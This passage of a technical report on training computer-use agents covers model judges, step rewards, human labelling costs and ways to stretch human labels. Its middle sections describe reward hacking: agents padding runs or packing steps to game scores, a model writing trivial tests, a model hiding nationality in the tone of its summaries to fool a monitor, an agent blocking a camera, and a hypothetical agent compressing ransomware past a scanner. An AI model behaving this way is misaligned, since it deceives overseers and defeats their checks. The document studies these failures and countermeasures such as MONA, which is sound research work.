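| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 | +8.2 | +12.4 |
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 | −7.4 | +17.7 |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | −16.9 | −13.9 |

Agents trained with CUAJudge improved the most by its own verdicts, but the scripts confirmed only about a sixth of that rise, compared with about two thirds of the rise under SeekJudge. On held-out tasks, average success was 25% for agents trained with CUAJudge, 30% with the scripts and 32% with SeekJudge.

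At first, CUAJudge passed fewer runs than the scripts did, so a check before training would have suggested it was too strict. It became too lenient only after the agents had adapted to it. OS-Themis stayed strict throughout and its gap with the scripts hardly changed, but its agents didn't learn much.

But the scripts also reject successful runs. If OSWorld's scripts passed only 56% of successful runs, like the web scripts that Lù and colleagues tested, and no failed ones, the 9.5-point rise under SeekJudge would mean a real improvement of about 17 points, more than the rise in SeekJudge's own pass rate. The same correction raises CUAJudge's 5.1 points to about 9, which still leaves 21 points of the rise in CUAJudge's own pass rate unexplained. Script errors could therefore account for the whole gap between script and judge under SeekJudge, but only a small part of it under CUAJudge.

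### How step rewards pay for padding

Step rewards can go wrong even if every label is right, because the way they are combined can give an agent a higher score for taking extra steps. For example, if the rewards are summed, the spreadsheet run with the repaired mistake can score higher than a flawless one.

Averaging removes that problem but still rewards harmless padding, because any step that scores above the run's current average raises that average. A run with 4 correct steps out of 5 scores 0.8. If the agent adds five harmless steps, such as opening and closing menus, the run has 9 correct steps out of 10 and scores 0.9, even though the original mistake is still there.

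Wan and colleagues also average their step scores, but an ordinary step scores 0. Padding therefore lowers the average of a good run, which is above 0, but raises the average of a bad one, which is below 0. If one of three steps is a wrong action (−0.15) and the others are ordinary, the average is −0.05. Three more ordinary steps would halve it to −0.025, and with their weight of 2, the penalty would shrink from 0.10 to 0.05. The effect is small, and their penalty for needless repetition would apply to the crudest padding.

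Models trained on math problems have learned such tricks. In *ScalePRM* (2025), models that earned part of their reward from the average step score split simple operations into many tiny steps. Under a different formula, they put the whole solution into a single step and got the maximum score of 1. A computer-use agent has less freedom because the harness decides what counts as a step, but it can still add steps by scrolling back and forth or reduce them by packing a whole task into one script.

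*Stop Summation* (2025) proposes scoring a solution by its worst step instead of the sum of its step scores. Padding then can't raise the score, since a run with one wrong step scores 0 at any length. This suits mathematics better than computer use. The spreadsheet agent would score 0 whether or not it repaired the formula, so the step reward would not encourage the repair.

Agents can also overdo behaviour that is useful in moderation. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a video-editing agent that earned step rewards for habits such as inspecting the footage and reflecting. After 30 training updates, its step reward was still rising but its outcome reward was falling. The agent kept gathering evidence and often stopped before committing to a final result.

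### Counter-measures

For the video-editing agent, reducing the weight of the step reward to zero between updates 20 and 30 prevented the decline. But the agent's average score on three types of task was 0.568, hardly better than the 0.559 it reached with outcome rewards alone.

**Penalties for redundant steps** discourage padding directly, but the judge has to tell wasted steps from useful ones. Step 4 of the spreadsheet run, clicking B12 to check the formula, could easily look redundant. Penalizing it would discourage the kind of checking that saved the run.

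**Rewards for change in progress** avoid that judgment. Let Φ(xₜ) be the judge's estimate of how much of the task is done in situation xₜ. Each step earns

rₜ = Φ(xₜ₊₁) − Φ(xₜ)

Over a run, the intermediate estimates cancel, so the total reward is the final estimate minus the first. An agent that types a formula, deletes it and types it again gains reward, loses it, then regains it. Harmless steps get no reward. However, if the judge rates the task complete with 1,180 in B12, the agent gets full credit for a wrong answer.

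Milestones also limit how much reward an agent can get by repeating actions. In ADMIRE, the agent must reach the milestones in order, and each one gives a bonus only once. Zheng and colleagues designed ADMIRE partly because ordinary step rewards can go to actions that work but achieve nothing. They also shrink the milestone reward over time, but the agent did no worse when they kept it constant. This differs from the result for the video-editing agent, perhaps because a fixed number of milestones leaves less to exploit.

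**Abstention** removes verdicts that judges disagree on, but not mistakes they all make. Developers also have to decide what reward to give an undecided run. In the arithmetic experiments, wrong rejections mostly slowed learning, while wrong acceptances could stop it, so counting undecided runs as failures looks safer than counting them as successes. But the agent would then learn to avoid work that is hard to verify, even when that work is good.

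Occasional accurate checks can also help. When Egashira and colleagues used the perfect checker on one step in ten, training that had stalled mostly recovered. Training that had collapsed needed it on every second step. In most cases the models kept the behaviour that fooled the faulty checker and learned to combine it with correct answers.

### Approving steps so that people understand the plan

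All of these counter-measures are meant to make the reward more accurate. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addresses multi-step reward hacking that nobody can detect, in which an agent earns a high reward through an unwanted plan whose separate steps may look harmless.

Their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, changes what each action can earn. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for rewards that arrive later, so an agent can learn to set up a trick now and collect the reward afterwards. Under MONA, an action earns only

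r = r(immediate) + r(approval)

where the approval is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be. "Myopic" means that training ignores all later rewards, which is the same as setting the discount γ to 0. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only those whose steps look useful to the overseer in advance.

Step rewards alone don't have this effect. PPO with GUI-Shepherd's scores passes later rewards back to earlier actions, so it could still reinforce a hidden plan. PRO-CUA is closer to MONA because it scores each action before execution, without using the rest of the run, although He and colleagues chose that design mainly to save computation.

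Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three small settings:

- **Programming.** A language model wrote tests and then code that had to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, so bad code passed. With MONA, its measured reward was lower but its code did better on proper tests.
- **Loan decisions.** A model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality and then decided from the new text. Nationality predicted the right answer perfectly in this artificial data. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide it in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality missed this. With MONA, nationality didn't affect the decisions.
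- **Moving boxes.** An agent on a small grid had to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. With ordinary training, it learned to block the camera and push in a second box for extra reward. With MONA, it didn't.

The MONA paper also gives a hypothetical example from computer use. An agent that has to earn money discovers that it can send ransomware by email, but a scanner catches the malicious code. Ordinary training against that scanner could teach the agent to compress the code to evade it. With MONA, compression would get no extra reward unless the overseer saw some benefit in it, so the overseer wouldn't have to anticipate this trick.

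MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step, such as code that just returns the answers needed to pass the tests. An agent can still gain by making an action look better to the overseer than it is. MONA also rules out good strategies that people don't understand, which is why Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend it for the systems of early 2025.

The protection also fails if the overseer uses the results of the action. In one version of the loan experiment, a frozen copy of the model finished the task, and the score of its decision served as the approval. The agent learned to influence the copy through the tone of the summary, and the hack returned. Step labels made in hindsight have the same weakness. These include Monte Carlo scores and labels like CUAStepBench's, which depend on whether the agent later repaired its mistake.

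*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) later tested imperfect approval by replacing the perfect overseer in the box-moving task with simple trained classifiers. The best agent never blocked the camera to cheat, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that rarely accomplishes anything has little chance to cheat. The result also comes from a single training run of 1,536 steps, while the original experiments used about a million.

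Foresight is also hard for human annotators. Suppose an agent proposes a one-line script that rewrites every formula in a workbook. An annotator who can't predict what the script will do has to either reject a method that may be good or approve it without really assessing it. Watching the script run would make the label more accurate, but the reward would then depend on the outcome. Farquhar and colleagues suggest making steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate, or asking a better forecaster, such as a research team or a prediction market. But a forecaster can bring the problem back. In the loan task, traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward without telling anyone why.

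## What does human supervision cost, and where does it stop scaling?

People can label runs more carefully than most model judges do, but a single day of reinforcement learning can produce thousands of runs. Whether human labels are practical depends on how many runs need them, how long each one takes and what annotators earn.

### A cost formula

The hours needed to label a set of runs are

hours = N × [a × (t + m × u) + v] / 60

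and the cost is

cost = w × hours + F

Here N is the number of runs, and a is the number of annotators who judge each run. Each annotator spends t minutes reading the run and giving a verdict, then u more minutes on each of m step labels. Review adds an average of v minutes per run, w is the hourly wage, and F covers fixed costs such as building the annotation tool and training people to use it. For demonstrations, t is the time to do the task, and m is zero.

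Suppose two annotators each judge the same 1,000 runs of 20 steps. Each annotator needs 5 minutes per run for a verdict and half a minute for each step label, and review adds another 5 minutes per run. That comes to 35 minutes per run, or about 580 hours for all 1,000 runs. Collecting only verdicts would take 15 minutes per run, or 250 hours in total.

### How long each kind of work takes

Demonstrations are fairly quick to record. The two annotators who worked for He, Jin and Liu needed roughly 3 minutes for each of their 312 recordings, or about 16 hours in total. Wang and colleagues' annotators took about 6 minutes per task for OpenCUA, but their tasks had about twice as many steps. Both groups took about 20 seconds per step, which suggests that recording time grows in proportion to the number of steps, at least for everyday tasks.

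Careful verdicts take much longer. Sun and colleagues spent about 800 hours on labelling and review for OSReward, or 47 minutes for each of the 1,019 runs they kept. Three annotators judged each of the 1,128 original runs, so a single verdict took less than 14 minutes on average, since the 800 hours also include reviews by pairs of senior researchers. If each reviewer spent 15 minutes on each of the 282 split runs and 373 candidates for the hard subset, a single verdict took about 8 minutes.

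A short comment takes less time. *AutoLibra* (Zhu, Cuvin and colleagues, 2025), a method that turns people's comments on agents into evaluation criteria, reports that annotators needed less than 5 minutes to comment on a run. But the annotators were five of the paper's authors, who read the runs as text. Other people would probably need longer to inspect screenshots of unfamiliar software.

Direct timings of step labels are hard to find, but related work gives a plausible range of about 20 to 96 seconds. A person needs about 20 seconds to perform a step, and Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) estimated that a person takes 96 seconds to write feedback on one turn in MINT, a test of text-based models. Pressing a button marked "positive" or "negative" should be faster than writing feedback, while explaining what the agent should have done could take just as long.

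At those rates, the 52,000 human labels behind GUI-Shepherd would have taken between about 290 and 1,390 hours. In *ComputerSD* (2026), a training method for computer-use agents, an agent attempted 222 tasks eight times each, producing 1,776 runs and 34,188 steps. The model Kimi K3 labelled every step and wrote guidance on what to do and what to avoid. People would have needed about 190 hours for this at 20 seconds per step, or 910 hours at 96 seconds. The higher figure is probably closer, because writing the guidance takes extra time.

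### What people earned, and who they were

Wang and colleagues paid about $20,000 for their 22,625 demonstrations. At ten tasks an hour, that is about 88 cents per demonstration and $9 an hour. Having Claude write the missing reasoning cost another 60 cents per task and brought the total to about $32,000. The MINT team used US wages to estimate a cost of $90 for 100 pieces of feedback, which works out to about $34 an hour. These two wages give a reasonable range for general annotators, although specialists would cost more.

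The recording itself took only about 2,260 hours, which two or three full-time workers could have finished in six months. Instead, 634 part-time workers did it over six months. They included students, staff at four annotation companies and workers on Prolific, a crowdsourcing platform. Prolific supplied 294 of the people but only 1,218 of the 24,095 recordings, or about four each. At one annotation company, 14 people produced 1,975 recordings, or 141 each. Every new annotator has to install the recorder and learn the rules, so setup takes much more time per recording when people contribute only a few.

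Recording people's own computers also requires work to protect their privacy. Wang and colleagues had annotators sign a consent form and let them inspect everything before uploading it. Staff then reviewed each recording by hand, GPT-4o scanned it for private information, and the team rejected any recording that contained some. People had to correct GPT-4o's false alarms, since it sometimes flagged a password field that the annotator had only looked at. The team describes the $20,000 only as annotation cost, so it may not include this checking. The dataset also leaves out people who declined to take part once they understood the risks, and who may use their computers differently from those who agreed.

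### The bill for one training run

In the reinforcement-learning experiments by Wan and colleagues, each training run had 75 updates, and each update used 64 attempts, eight at each of eight tasks. That makes 4,800 runs to judge. The table estimates what human verdicts would have cost, using the two wages above:

| Labelling method | Minutes per run | Hours | Cost at $9 an hour | Cost at $34 an hour |
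|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three annotators and review, as for OSReward | 47 | 3,800 | $34,000 | $128,000 |
| One annotator, upper estimate from OSReward | 14 | 1,100 | $10,000 | $39,000 |
| One annotator, 5 minutes | 5 | 400 | $3,600 | $13,600 |

The last row may be the most realistic for this experiment, because Wan and colleagues stopped each training attempt after 15 steps, whereas OSReward includes runs of up to 100 steps. Even so, paying people would have cost far more than the computing. Training used eight A100 processors for about a day, which would cost under $400 at an assumed $2 per processor-hour.

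Step labels would require 72,000 judgments, which would take one annotator between 400 and 1,920 hours. That is at least as much work as the 5-minute verdicts.

Research also requires many training runs. Wan and colleagues compared their judge with two others on two base models and three parts of OSWorld, which took 18 training runs and 86,400 verdicts from model judges. At 14 minutes per verdict, one annotator would need about 20,000 hours, or ten years of full-time work. This is a strong practical reason to use model judges in experiments, even when people would be more accurate.

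### What model judges cost

Sun and colleagues published the cost of judging all 1,019 OSReward runs with several models, mostly at list prices from around May 2026. The table scales those costs up to larger numbers of runs. OS-Shepherd-9B is their small open judge model, trained on verdicts that stronger judges agreed on.

| Judge | Cents per run | 4,800 runs | One million runs | Accuracy | Failed runs accepted |
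|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.4 | $405 | $84,000 | 89.7% | 11% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 | $214 | $45,000 | 89.5% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.20 | $10 | $2,000 | 87.0% | 20% |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | 0.13 | $6 | $1,300 | 86.1% | 14% |

A human verdict that takes 14 minutes costs about $2 to $8, or 25 to 95 times the price of a verdict from Claude Opus 4.8. Judging a million runs with one annotator each would take about 236,000 hours, or nearly 120 years of full-time work. Using the full OSReward procedure on the same runs would take about 390 years of full-time work and cost between $7 million and $27 million.

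In 2023, having GPT-4 write the feedback for MINT already cost about 7% as much as hiring people would have, and the team found it as helpful as human feedback.

Sun and colleagues consider frontier judges too expensive for training. In their example, a modest training run uses 51,200 verdicts, which would cost about $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $68 with OS-Shepherd-9B. That difference matters to a university group that repeats such runs many times. A company that trains frontier models could easily pay $84,000 for a million verdicts, so the judge's errors matter more to it than the price.

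The cheaper judges make worse mistakes. Gemini 3 Flash accepts nearly twice as many failed runs as Claude Opus 4.8. OS-Shepherd-9B costs slightly less than Gemini 3 Flash and accepts fewer failed runs, but it also rejects more of the successful runs. On the hard subset, OS-Shepherd-9B is right 60.2% of the time, compared with 69.7% for Claude Opus 4.8.

These prices also depend on how much of the run the judge is given. Using only the last five screenshots, as Sun and colleagues do, keeps the cost down. Wan and colleagues measured the largest request that each of three judges made. At 52 images, it was about 12,000 tokens for SeekJudge, 48,000 for OS-Themis and 80,000 for CUAJudge. If those trends continued, CUAJudge would fill a 128,000-token context window at about 90 images and OS-Themis at about 160, so neither, in its current form, could judge the 300-step runs of OSWorld 2.0. SeekJudge,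 which works from text summaries, would reach the limit at about 700 images.

An agentic judge can investigate more thoroughly, but it costs much more. OpenAI's Codex agent cost about a hundred times as much as SeekJudge-9B on the same runs and was about 8 points more accurate on CUAStepBench.

### How much do more demonstrations help?

The cost of a demonstration says little about its value without knowing how much the agent improves. Wang and colleagues measured this in 2025 by training Qwen2-VL, a model with 7 billion parameters, on different amounts of their data:

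| Change in training data | Increase in demonstrations | Effect on success |
|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu, 3,000 to 10,000 | 3.3 times | 1.72 times, averaged over three tests |
| Windows and macOS, 3,000 to 14,000 | 4.7 times | 2.25 times, averaged over three tests |
| All systems, 7,000 to 27,000 | 3.9 times | 1.9 times on OSWorld (9.8% to 18.5%) |

In all three cases, success grew roughly with the square root of the number of demonstrations, so doubling the success rate took about four times as much data. If the trend continued, raising the OSWorld score from 18.5% to 37% would take about 81,000 more demonstrations. At the project's rate of about $1.40 each, including the synthetic reasoning, they would cost $114,000. Time would be the bigger problem, since collecting them at the same pace would take nearly two more years. The curve must also flatten eventually, because success can't exceed 100%.

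Demonstrations were most useful on the operating system they came from. Models trained on Ubuntu data did better on OSWorld, which runs on Ubuntu, while models trained on Windows and macOS data did better on a Windows test. But some of the skill transferred between systems. In the last row of the table, the OSWorld score nearly doubled even though 17,000 of the roughly 20,000 additional demonstrations came from Windows and macOS.

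A better base model can raise success rates without new human work. Wang and colleagues trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on the same set of about 38,000 demonstrations, and the models scored 26.6% and 34.8% respectively on OSWorld-Verified. Under the square-root trend, a gain of that size would take about 70% more demonstrations, although the two models also differed in the rest of their training.

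Applying this curve to agents from late 2026 would be risky, because it comes from a small model that had a lot to learn from ordinary office tasks. Leading agents now score around 90% on OSWorld-Verified, so another recording of someone changing a browser setting would probably teach them very little. They need demonstrations of tasks they still fail, and those demonstrations take longer to record.

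### Training can't wait for people

Hiring more annotators doesn't shorten the time each person needs to read a run. In their experiments, Wan and colleagues updated their agents about every 19 minutes. Each update used 64 verdicts, which would take one person about 15 hours at 14 minutes each. Six annotators, the number who labelled OSReward, would need two and a half hours per update. Working eight-hour days, they would take nearly five weeks to judge the runs for all 75 updates, while the training took one day with a model judge.

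Hiring 64 people would cut the wait to 14 minutes per update, but only if they worked in shifts around the clock and sat idle while the agent attempted its next tasks. Wan and colleagues considered even a few seconds of waiting worth removing. They redesigned their system so that SeekJudge starts reading a run before it ends, which cut the average time for one round of interaction from 58.5 to 48.8 seconds.

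Developers could keep training while people label, but the labels would be for actions taken by an older version of the agent. Because PPO and GRPO clip each update, a positive label that arrives a week later has no effect if other updates have already raised the action's probability past the clipping limit. Supervised fine-tuning and reward-model training can use old labels more easily, so human labels fit those stages better.

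### Labels go out of date

A label on a recorded run stays correct but becomes less useful as the agent changes. If the spreadsheet agent has learned to select the full range, another hundred labels on the short range won't help it. It may also have started to overwrite existing notes, a mistake that no earlier annotator saw. Zhu and colleagues found that agents develop new kinds of failure as they improve, so in each round of their experiments on improving agents, they collected comments on 18 new runs, which took at most an hour and a half.

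Step labels based on the agent's chance of success can also become wrong as the agent learns. Suppose the agent always types the wrong formula first but later learns to notice and repair it. Checking the formula, once a rare step that greatly raised the chance of success, becomes a routine one that hardly affects it. Labels based only on the instruction and the screen don't have this problem.

The labels used to test a judge also need replacing, because a judge that looks strict at first can become too lenient once agents adapt to it, as CUAJudge did. Developers who rely on a model judge therefore still need to keep collecting human labels on recent runs.

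Scripts need maintenance, which adds to the cost of writing them. Wan and colleagues point out that a script can stop working when an application's internal structure changes, and that its stored answer can become wrong when a live website changes. For example, a task that asks who a company's chief executive is needs a new answer after each appointment.

### Better agents need longer and more expert labelling

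The tasks in OSWorld 2.0 take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, 16 times as long as an OpenCUA demonstration. Collecting 22,625 demonstrations of that length would take about 36,000 hours and cost between $330,000 and $1.2 million at the two wages used above. Labelling every step of one 300-step run would take between 100 minutes and 8 hours.

Those wages are also too low for many such tasks. Wang and colleagues let annotators choose their own tasks because people differ in how well they know professional software, and GPT-4o classified only 12.9% of the resulting tasks as requiring professional knowledge. They acknowledge that their annotators may not know the most efficient method, such as a keyboard shortcut or a script. An agent that works faster than an annotator could get worse by imitating that person. To supervise it, developers would need people who can use the software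 better than the agent can, and those people are scarcer and more expensive.

Stronger agents also make many verdicts uninformative, because more of their GRPO groups have the same result on every attempt. With eight independent attempts per task, this happens in fewer than 1% of groups when the agent succeeds half the time, 43% when it succeeds 90% of the time, and 85% when it succeeds 98% of the time, the score the best agents reach on browser-based office tasks. Annotators would have to judge most of those runs before anyone knew the group was useless. Developers can move on to harder tasks, but those usually take longer to judge.

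Errors also become harder to find. In *ComputerSD*, the labelling model marked 60% of steps as incorrect, although 43% of the runs succeeded, so its rule was evidently strict. In CUAStepBench, people marked about 9% as incorrect. A strong agent might make one serious error in 300 steps. The table shows what happens to human labelling as errors become rarer, assuming that each label takes 20 seconds and that annotators mislabel 2% of both correct and incorrect steps:

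| Share of steps that are errors | Labelling time per error | Flagged steps that are real errors |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 33 seconds | 99% |
| 9% | 3.7 minutes | 83% |
| 1% | 33 minutes | 33% |
| 1 in 300 | 100 minutes | 14% |

In every row, annotators label 98% of steps correctly. But when only 1% of steps are errors, two thirds of the steps they flag are fine, and training on those labels would discourage good actions more often than bad ones. Having a second annotator confirm each flag would raise the share of flags that are correct from 33% to 96% if the two made independent mistakes, but would raise it less if they made some of the same mistakes.

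## Which methods get more out of each hour of human work?

People can't judge every run in a large training project, so researchers look for methods that let one hour of human work affect many runs. A person can label a few examples and have models label the rest, or write a script that checks every later attempt at a task. Most of these methods rely on a model that already judges or acts better than the one in training, which makes them harder to apply to the strongest agents.

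### Expanding about 20 labelled runs

Wan and colleagues trained their small judge, SeekJudge-9B, on 11,094 runs that larger models had labelled. People labelled only about 20, putting every step of each run into one of the nine classes and scoring the whole run from 0 to 100 on seven scales, including progress, redundancy and the strength of the evidence for success. A coding agent, Claude Code, then used these runs to improve DeepSeek-V3.2's labelling prompt, revising it after reading the cases that the model had got wrong.

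Once the instructions were settled, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash judged all 11,094 runs. Wan and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B to reproduce their outputs in each of SeekJudge's four roles. The trained judge finds 33% of the wrong steps in CUAStepBench. An untrained Qwen3-VL-8B in the same framework finds 20%, at slightly lower precision, and a pair of much larger models finds 43%. The untrained model is from an older series, so training may not explain all of the improvement.

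The figure of 20 leaves out a lot of human work. People recorded about 6,500 of the 11,094 runs as demonstrations for OpenCUA, which took roughly 650 hours at six minutes each. People also wrote every task goal.

The judge also needed further labels to turn its seven scores into one verdict. Wan and colleagues fitted a small statistical model to combine the scores, using three benchmarks, two with human verdicts and one with script verdicts, and tested the judge on the same three. This could have inflated its results, but F1 changed by less than two points when they scored each run with a version fitted without that run.

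For reinforcement learning, another version of SeekJudge was fitted on about 1,000 runs scored by OSWorld's scripts. Agents trained with it on Impress reached 38.8%, compared with 36.5% for the benchmark-fitted version and 30.4% for the scripts alone. The benchmark-fitted result shows that SeekJudge can train better agents than the scripts do without learning from their scores.

Twenty labelled runs are enough to show a model how to apply a rule, such as one on whether a repaired mistake counts as correct, but they can't cover many rare situations. Wan and colleagues didn't test in their ablations whether more labelled runs would make a better judge.

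### Keeping the runs on which judges agree

Sun and colleagues used no new human labels to build OS-Shepherd-100K, the training data for their OS-Shepherd judges. They had several strong models judge each run, with varying numbers of screenshots, and collected 321,631 verdicts. They kept a run only if the verdicts were nearly unanimous and none of the strongest judges disagreed. Roughly 85% of runs passed, leaving about 70,000 runs. Each training example also includes one judge's written reasoning, usually Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

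Sun and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen3.5 models on this data. They then gave each a short round of reinforcement learning on about 3,100 runs, mostly false successes that the model judged correctly on some tries and wrongly on others. The table compares the results on OSReward with the original models and with Gemini 3.1 Pro:

| Judge | Accuracy | Successes rejected | Failures accepted | Accuracy on hard subset |
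|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 76.7% | 1% | 40% | 39.4% |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | 86.1% | 13% | 14% | 60.2% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 82.2% | 8% | 26% | 51.1% |
| OS-Shepherd-35B | 85.6% | 15% | 14% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.9% | 10% | 14% | 61.6% |

Training removed most of the small model's leniency, but the model now rejects more good runs. It comes close to Gemini 3.1 Pro and costs 30 to 60 times less to run than the best frontier judges. Part of its gain on the hard subset comes from being stricter, since about 70% of those runs are failures. Weighting accuracy on successes and failures equally gives a smaller improvement, from 55.9% to 61.9%.

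Like abstention, selecting by agreement keeps the mistakes that all the judges share. Suppose three judges are each wrong on 10 of 100 runs. If their errors are independent, they agree on about 73 runs, and almost none of those verdicts are wrong. But suppose they agree on 85 runs, and exactly one judge is wrong on each of the other 15. Those runs account for 15 of the judges' 30 errors, so the remaining 15 must come from five runs on which all three are wrong. About 6% of the labels they agree on are wrong, and adding similar judges would remove few of these errors.

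OS-Shepherd's data may contain mistakes of this kind. About 38% of the verdicts are on OpenCUA demonstrations, which people performed and reviewers screened. The judges rejected the run in 31% of verdicts on the Windows and macOS recordings and 22% of verdicts on the Ubuntu ones. Some of these demonstrations may be incomplete, but if the judges all tend to reject good human work, the filter will pass those rejections on as training labels.

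Sun and colleagues say the retained labels "prove reliable in practice", based on how well the trained judges perform. Having people check a sample would test the labels directly, but each run would need more than one annotator, because a single person may be wrong more often than the labels. Checking 300 runs with the full OSReward procedure would take about 235 hours. If 5% of the labels were wrong, that sample would measure the error rate to within about 2.5 percentage points.

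### Keeping only the good steps of a run

*WebSTAR* (He, Chawla and colleagues, 2025) found that even successful runs can contain many bad actions. It used a strong agent, OpenAI's computer-use model of early 2025, to generate training data for weaker ones. The agent attempted 1,326 web tasks 16 times each, and GPT-4o kept the 13,338 runs it judged successful. Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, then wrote reasoning for every step and graded the action from 0 to 10, marking it down if a better one was available. Fewer than half of the steps scored above 5.

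He, Chawla and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL models by supervised fine-tuning and computed the loss only on steps that scored above 5. OpenCUA's developers similarly excluded the mistakes in human demonstrations from the loss.

The table gives success rates for the 7-billion-parameter model, with 95% confidence intervals from four attempts per task:

| Test | Trained on all steps | Trained on good steps |
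|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 32.6% ± 3.5 | 43.4% ± 3.8 |
| Mind2Web-Live | 14.8% ± 6.2 | 17.2% ± 4.6 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 12.3% ± 3.9 | 17.0% ± 5.7 |

The gain on WebVoyager is large and clear, and it took about half as many training steps. On the other two tests, the intervals overlap too much for us to be sure of a gain. The report's main claim, a lead of more than 15 points over UI-TARS-1.5-7B, relies on a separate WebVoyager score of 47.0%. With the four-attempt average, the lead is 13 points.

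Both versions of the agent learned from the same runs, which makes this a better test of step filtering than most. But the step filter also added a second judge, o4-mini. GPT-4o is lenient, so some of the runs it marked successful had probably failed, and o4-mini may have helped partly by removing bad steps from those runs. Judging each run more strictly might have produced some of the same improvement. GPT-4o also graded the final tests, so an agent that learned to fail in ways GPT-4o marks as success would have scored too high.

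The filter improved the data despite many grading errors. He, Chawla and colleagues graded 100 steps by hand and agreed with o4-mini on 73, for a kappa of about 0.46. They considered 52 of the steps good. Of the 47 steps that o4-mini rated good, they agreed on 36, so filtering raised the share of good steps from 52% to 77%. It also discarded 16 good steps, often because o4-mini graded exploratory steps too low. That loss matters little when an agent can generate more runs, but regularly discarding exploration could leave the agent with too few examples of checking its work.

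Stricter filtering helped only up to a point. With the amount of training data held at 100,000 steps, raising the filtering cut-off from 2 to 5 improved success on WebVoyager from 29.7% to 43.3%, but a cut-off of 8 gave 42.5%. The benefit seems to come mainly from removing clearly bad steps.

To make grading cheaper, He, Chawla and colleagues trained StepRM, a 7-billion-parameter process reward model, on 200,000 grades from o4-mini. Their description of StepRM as matching o4-mini holds for the 32-billion-parameter agent, which reached 45.7% on WebVoyager with StepRM's filtering and 45.4% with o4-mini's. The smaller agent scored 3 to 5 points lower with StepRM than with o4-mini on all three tests.

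This approach needs a teacher that is better than the student. OpenAI's agent scored 69.2% on WebVoyager, so a 7-billion-parameter model could learn a lot from its good steps. A developer training the strongest agent available has no such teacher and would have to filter the agent's own runs.

### Turning feedback into words

Written advice, like a person's correction, can give an agent a better action to take in place of a wrong one. *ComputerSD* trains an agent on such advice. It fine-tunes an 8-billion-parameter model, the analyser, on labels and advice that Kimi K3 wrote for 34,188 steps. During reinforcement learning, the analyser compares the screens before and after each action, then returns a score and advice for that situation.

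The advice becomes a training signal through self-distillation, in which a model learns from a better-informed copy of itself. The agent doesn't act again. The system takes the response it already gave and recalculates the probability of each token as if the advice had been in the context:

δ = log π(token | context and advice) − log π(token | context)

A negative δ means the advice makes the token less likely, which suggests the agent should use that token less. For example, the agent types the short range, and the advice is to include the last row. If the advice lowers the probability of the token "B10" from 0.5 to 0.1, δ is −1.61.

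These shifts are unreliable by themselves, because adding advice changes the probability of every token, including harmless ones. During training, more than 80% of the tokens in correct steps became less likely. ComputerSD therefore weights each shift by how well it fits the analyser's score s for the step:

weight = σ(5sδ)

If s is +1 for a good step and −1 for a bad one, the shift for "B10" gets a weight of almost 1, because the step was bad and the advice made the token less likely. The same shift in a good step would get a weight near 0.

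The agents also learn from OSWorld's success scripts through ordinary GRPO. The table compares this combination with GRPO alone, using averages over three evaluations:

| Base model | Training | OSWorld-Verified | Held-out applications | WindowsAgentArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | None | 33.8% | 23.0% | 19.2% |
| | GRPO | 37.9% | 21.6% | 23.3% |
| | ComputerSD | 39.8% | 27.5% | 24.5% |
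| EvoCUA-8B | None | 41.3% | 31.6% | 24.4% |
| | GRPO | 43.8% | 30.2% | 24.2% |
| | ComputerSD | 47.9% | 35.4% | 27.8% |

GRPO alone made both agents slightly worse at held-out tasks in unfamiliar applications. ComputerSD beat GRPO on these by only about eight tasks out of 139 for one agent and seven for the other, and the three evaluations don't capture variation between training runs. On the 222 training tasks, the Qwen agent did slightly better with GRPO alone than with ComputerSD.

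The results depend heavily on the quality of the advice and on the settings. With an analyser that hadn't learned from Kimi K3's labels, the Qwen agent reached 38.0%, about the same as with GRPO alone. Removing the weights lowered its score to 36.6%, and using fixed advice written before the run lowered it to 35.0%. Making the advice count ten times as much in training gave 35.6%, and making it count a tenth as much gave 37.1%. Developers who used this method on a different agent might have to search for settings that work, which would reduce its benefit.

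ComputerSD saves runs more reliably than it saves time. The Qwen agent trained with it matched GRPO's final score in 56% as many runs, but ComputerSD processed 57% as many runs per hour, so training took about as long. EvoCUA needed 22% as many runs and about 40% of the time.

### Estimating a step's value by continuing from it

Monte Carlo estimation, which Math-Shepherd uses in mathematics, needs no step labels from people or models. It scores each point in a task by how often attempts continued from there succeed, and measures a step's contribution by how much the step changes that success rate. People still have to supply a way to check the final result.

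The estimates are noisy when there are few continuations. For the agent that types the short range half the time and repairs half of those mistakes, the mistake lowers the chance of success from 0.75 to 0.5. With eight continuations from each screen, the estimate of that difference has a standard error of 0.23, almost as large as the 0.25 difference. Reducing the error to 0.05 would take about 175 continuations from each screen. He, Chawla and colleagues give this variance as a reason to grade steps with a model instead.

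Math-Shepherd also has a simpler rule that marks a step as good if any continuation succeeds. With eight continuations, the short range would be marked as good 99.6% of the time, because the agent would almost certainly repair it in at least one of them. The rule is a poor fit for computer use because agents can undo many of their mistakes.

The method also requires resetting the computer before each continuation, which is rarely possible with live services. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Agent World Model in the Wild* that these services also change over time and that an agent's experiments on them can have unintended effects.

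Even with perfect resets, scoring one 300-step run would take about 450,000 actions, or about 1,000 hours of machine time if a full run takes 40 minutes. Without saved states, the system would have to replay the earlier actions before each continuation, which would roughly double the number of actions.

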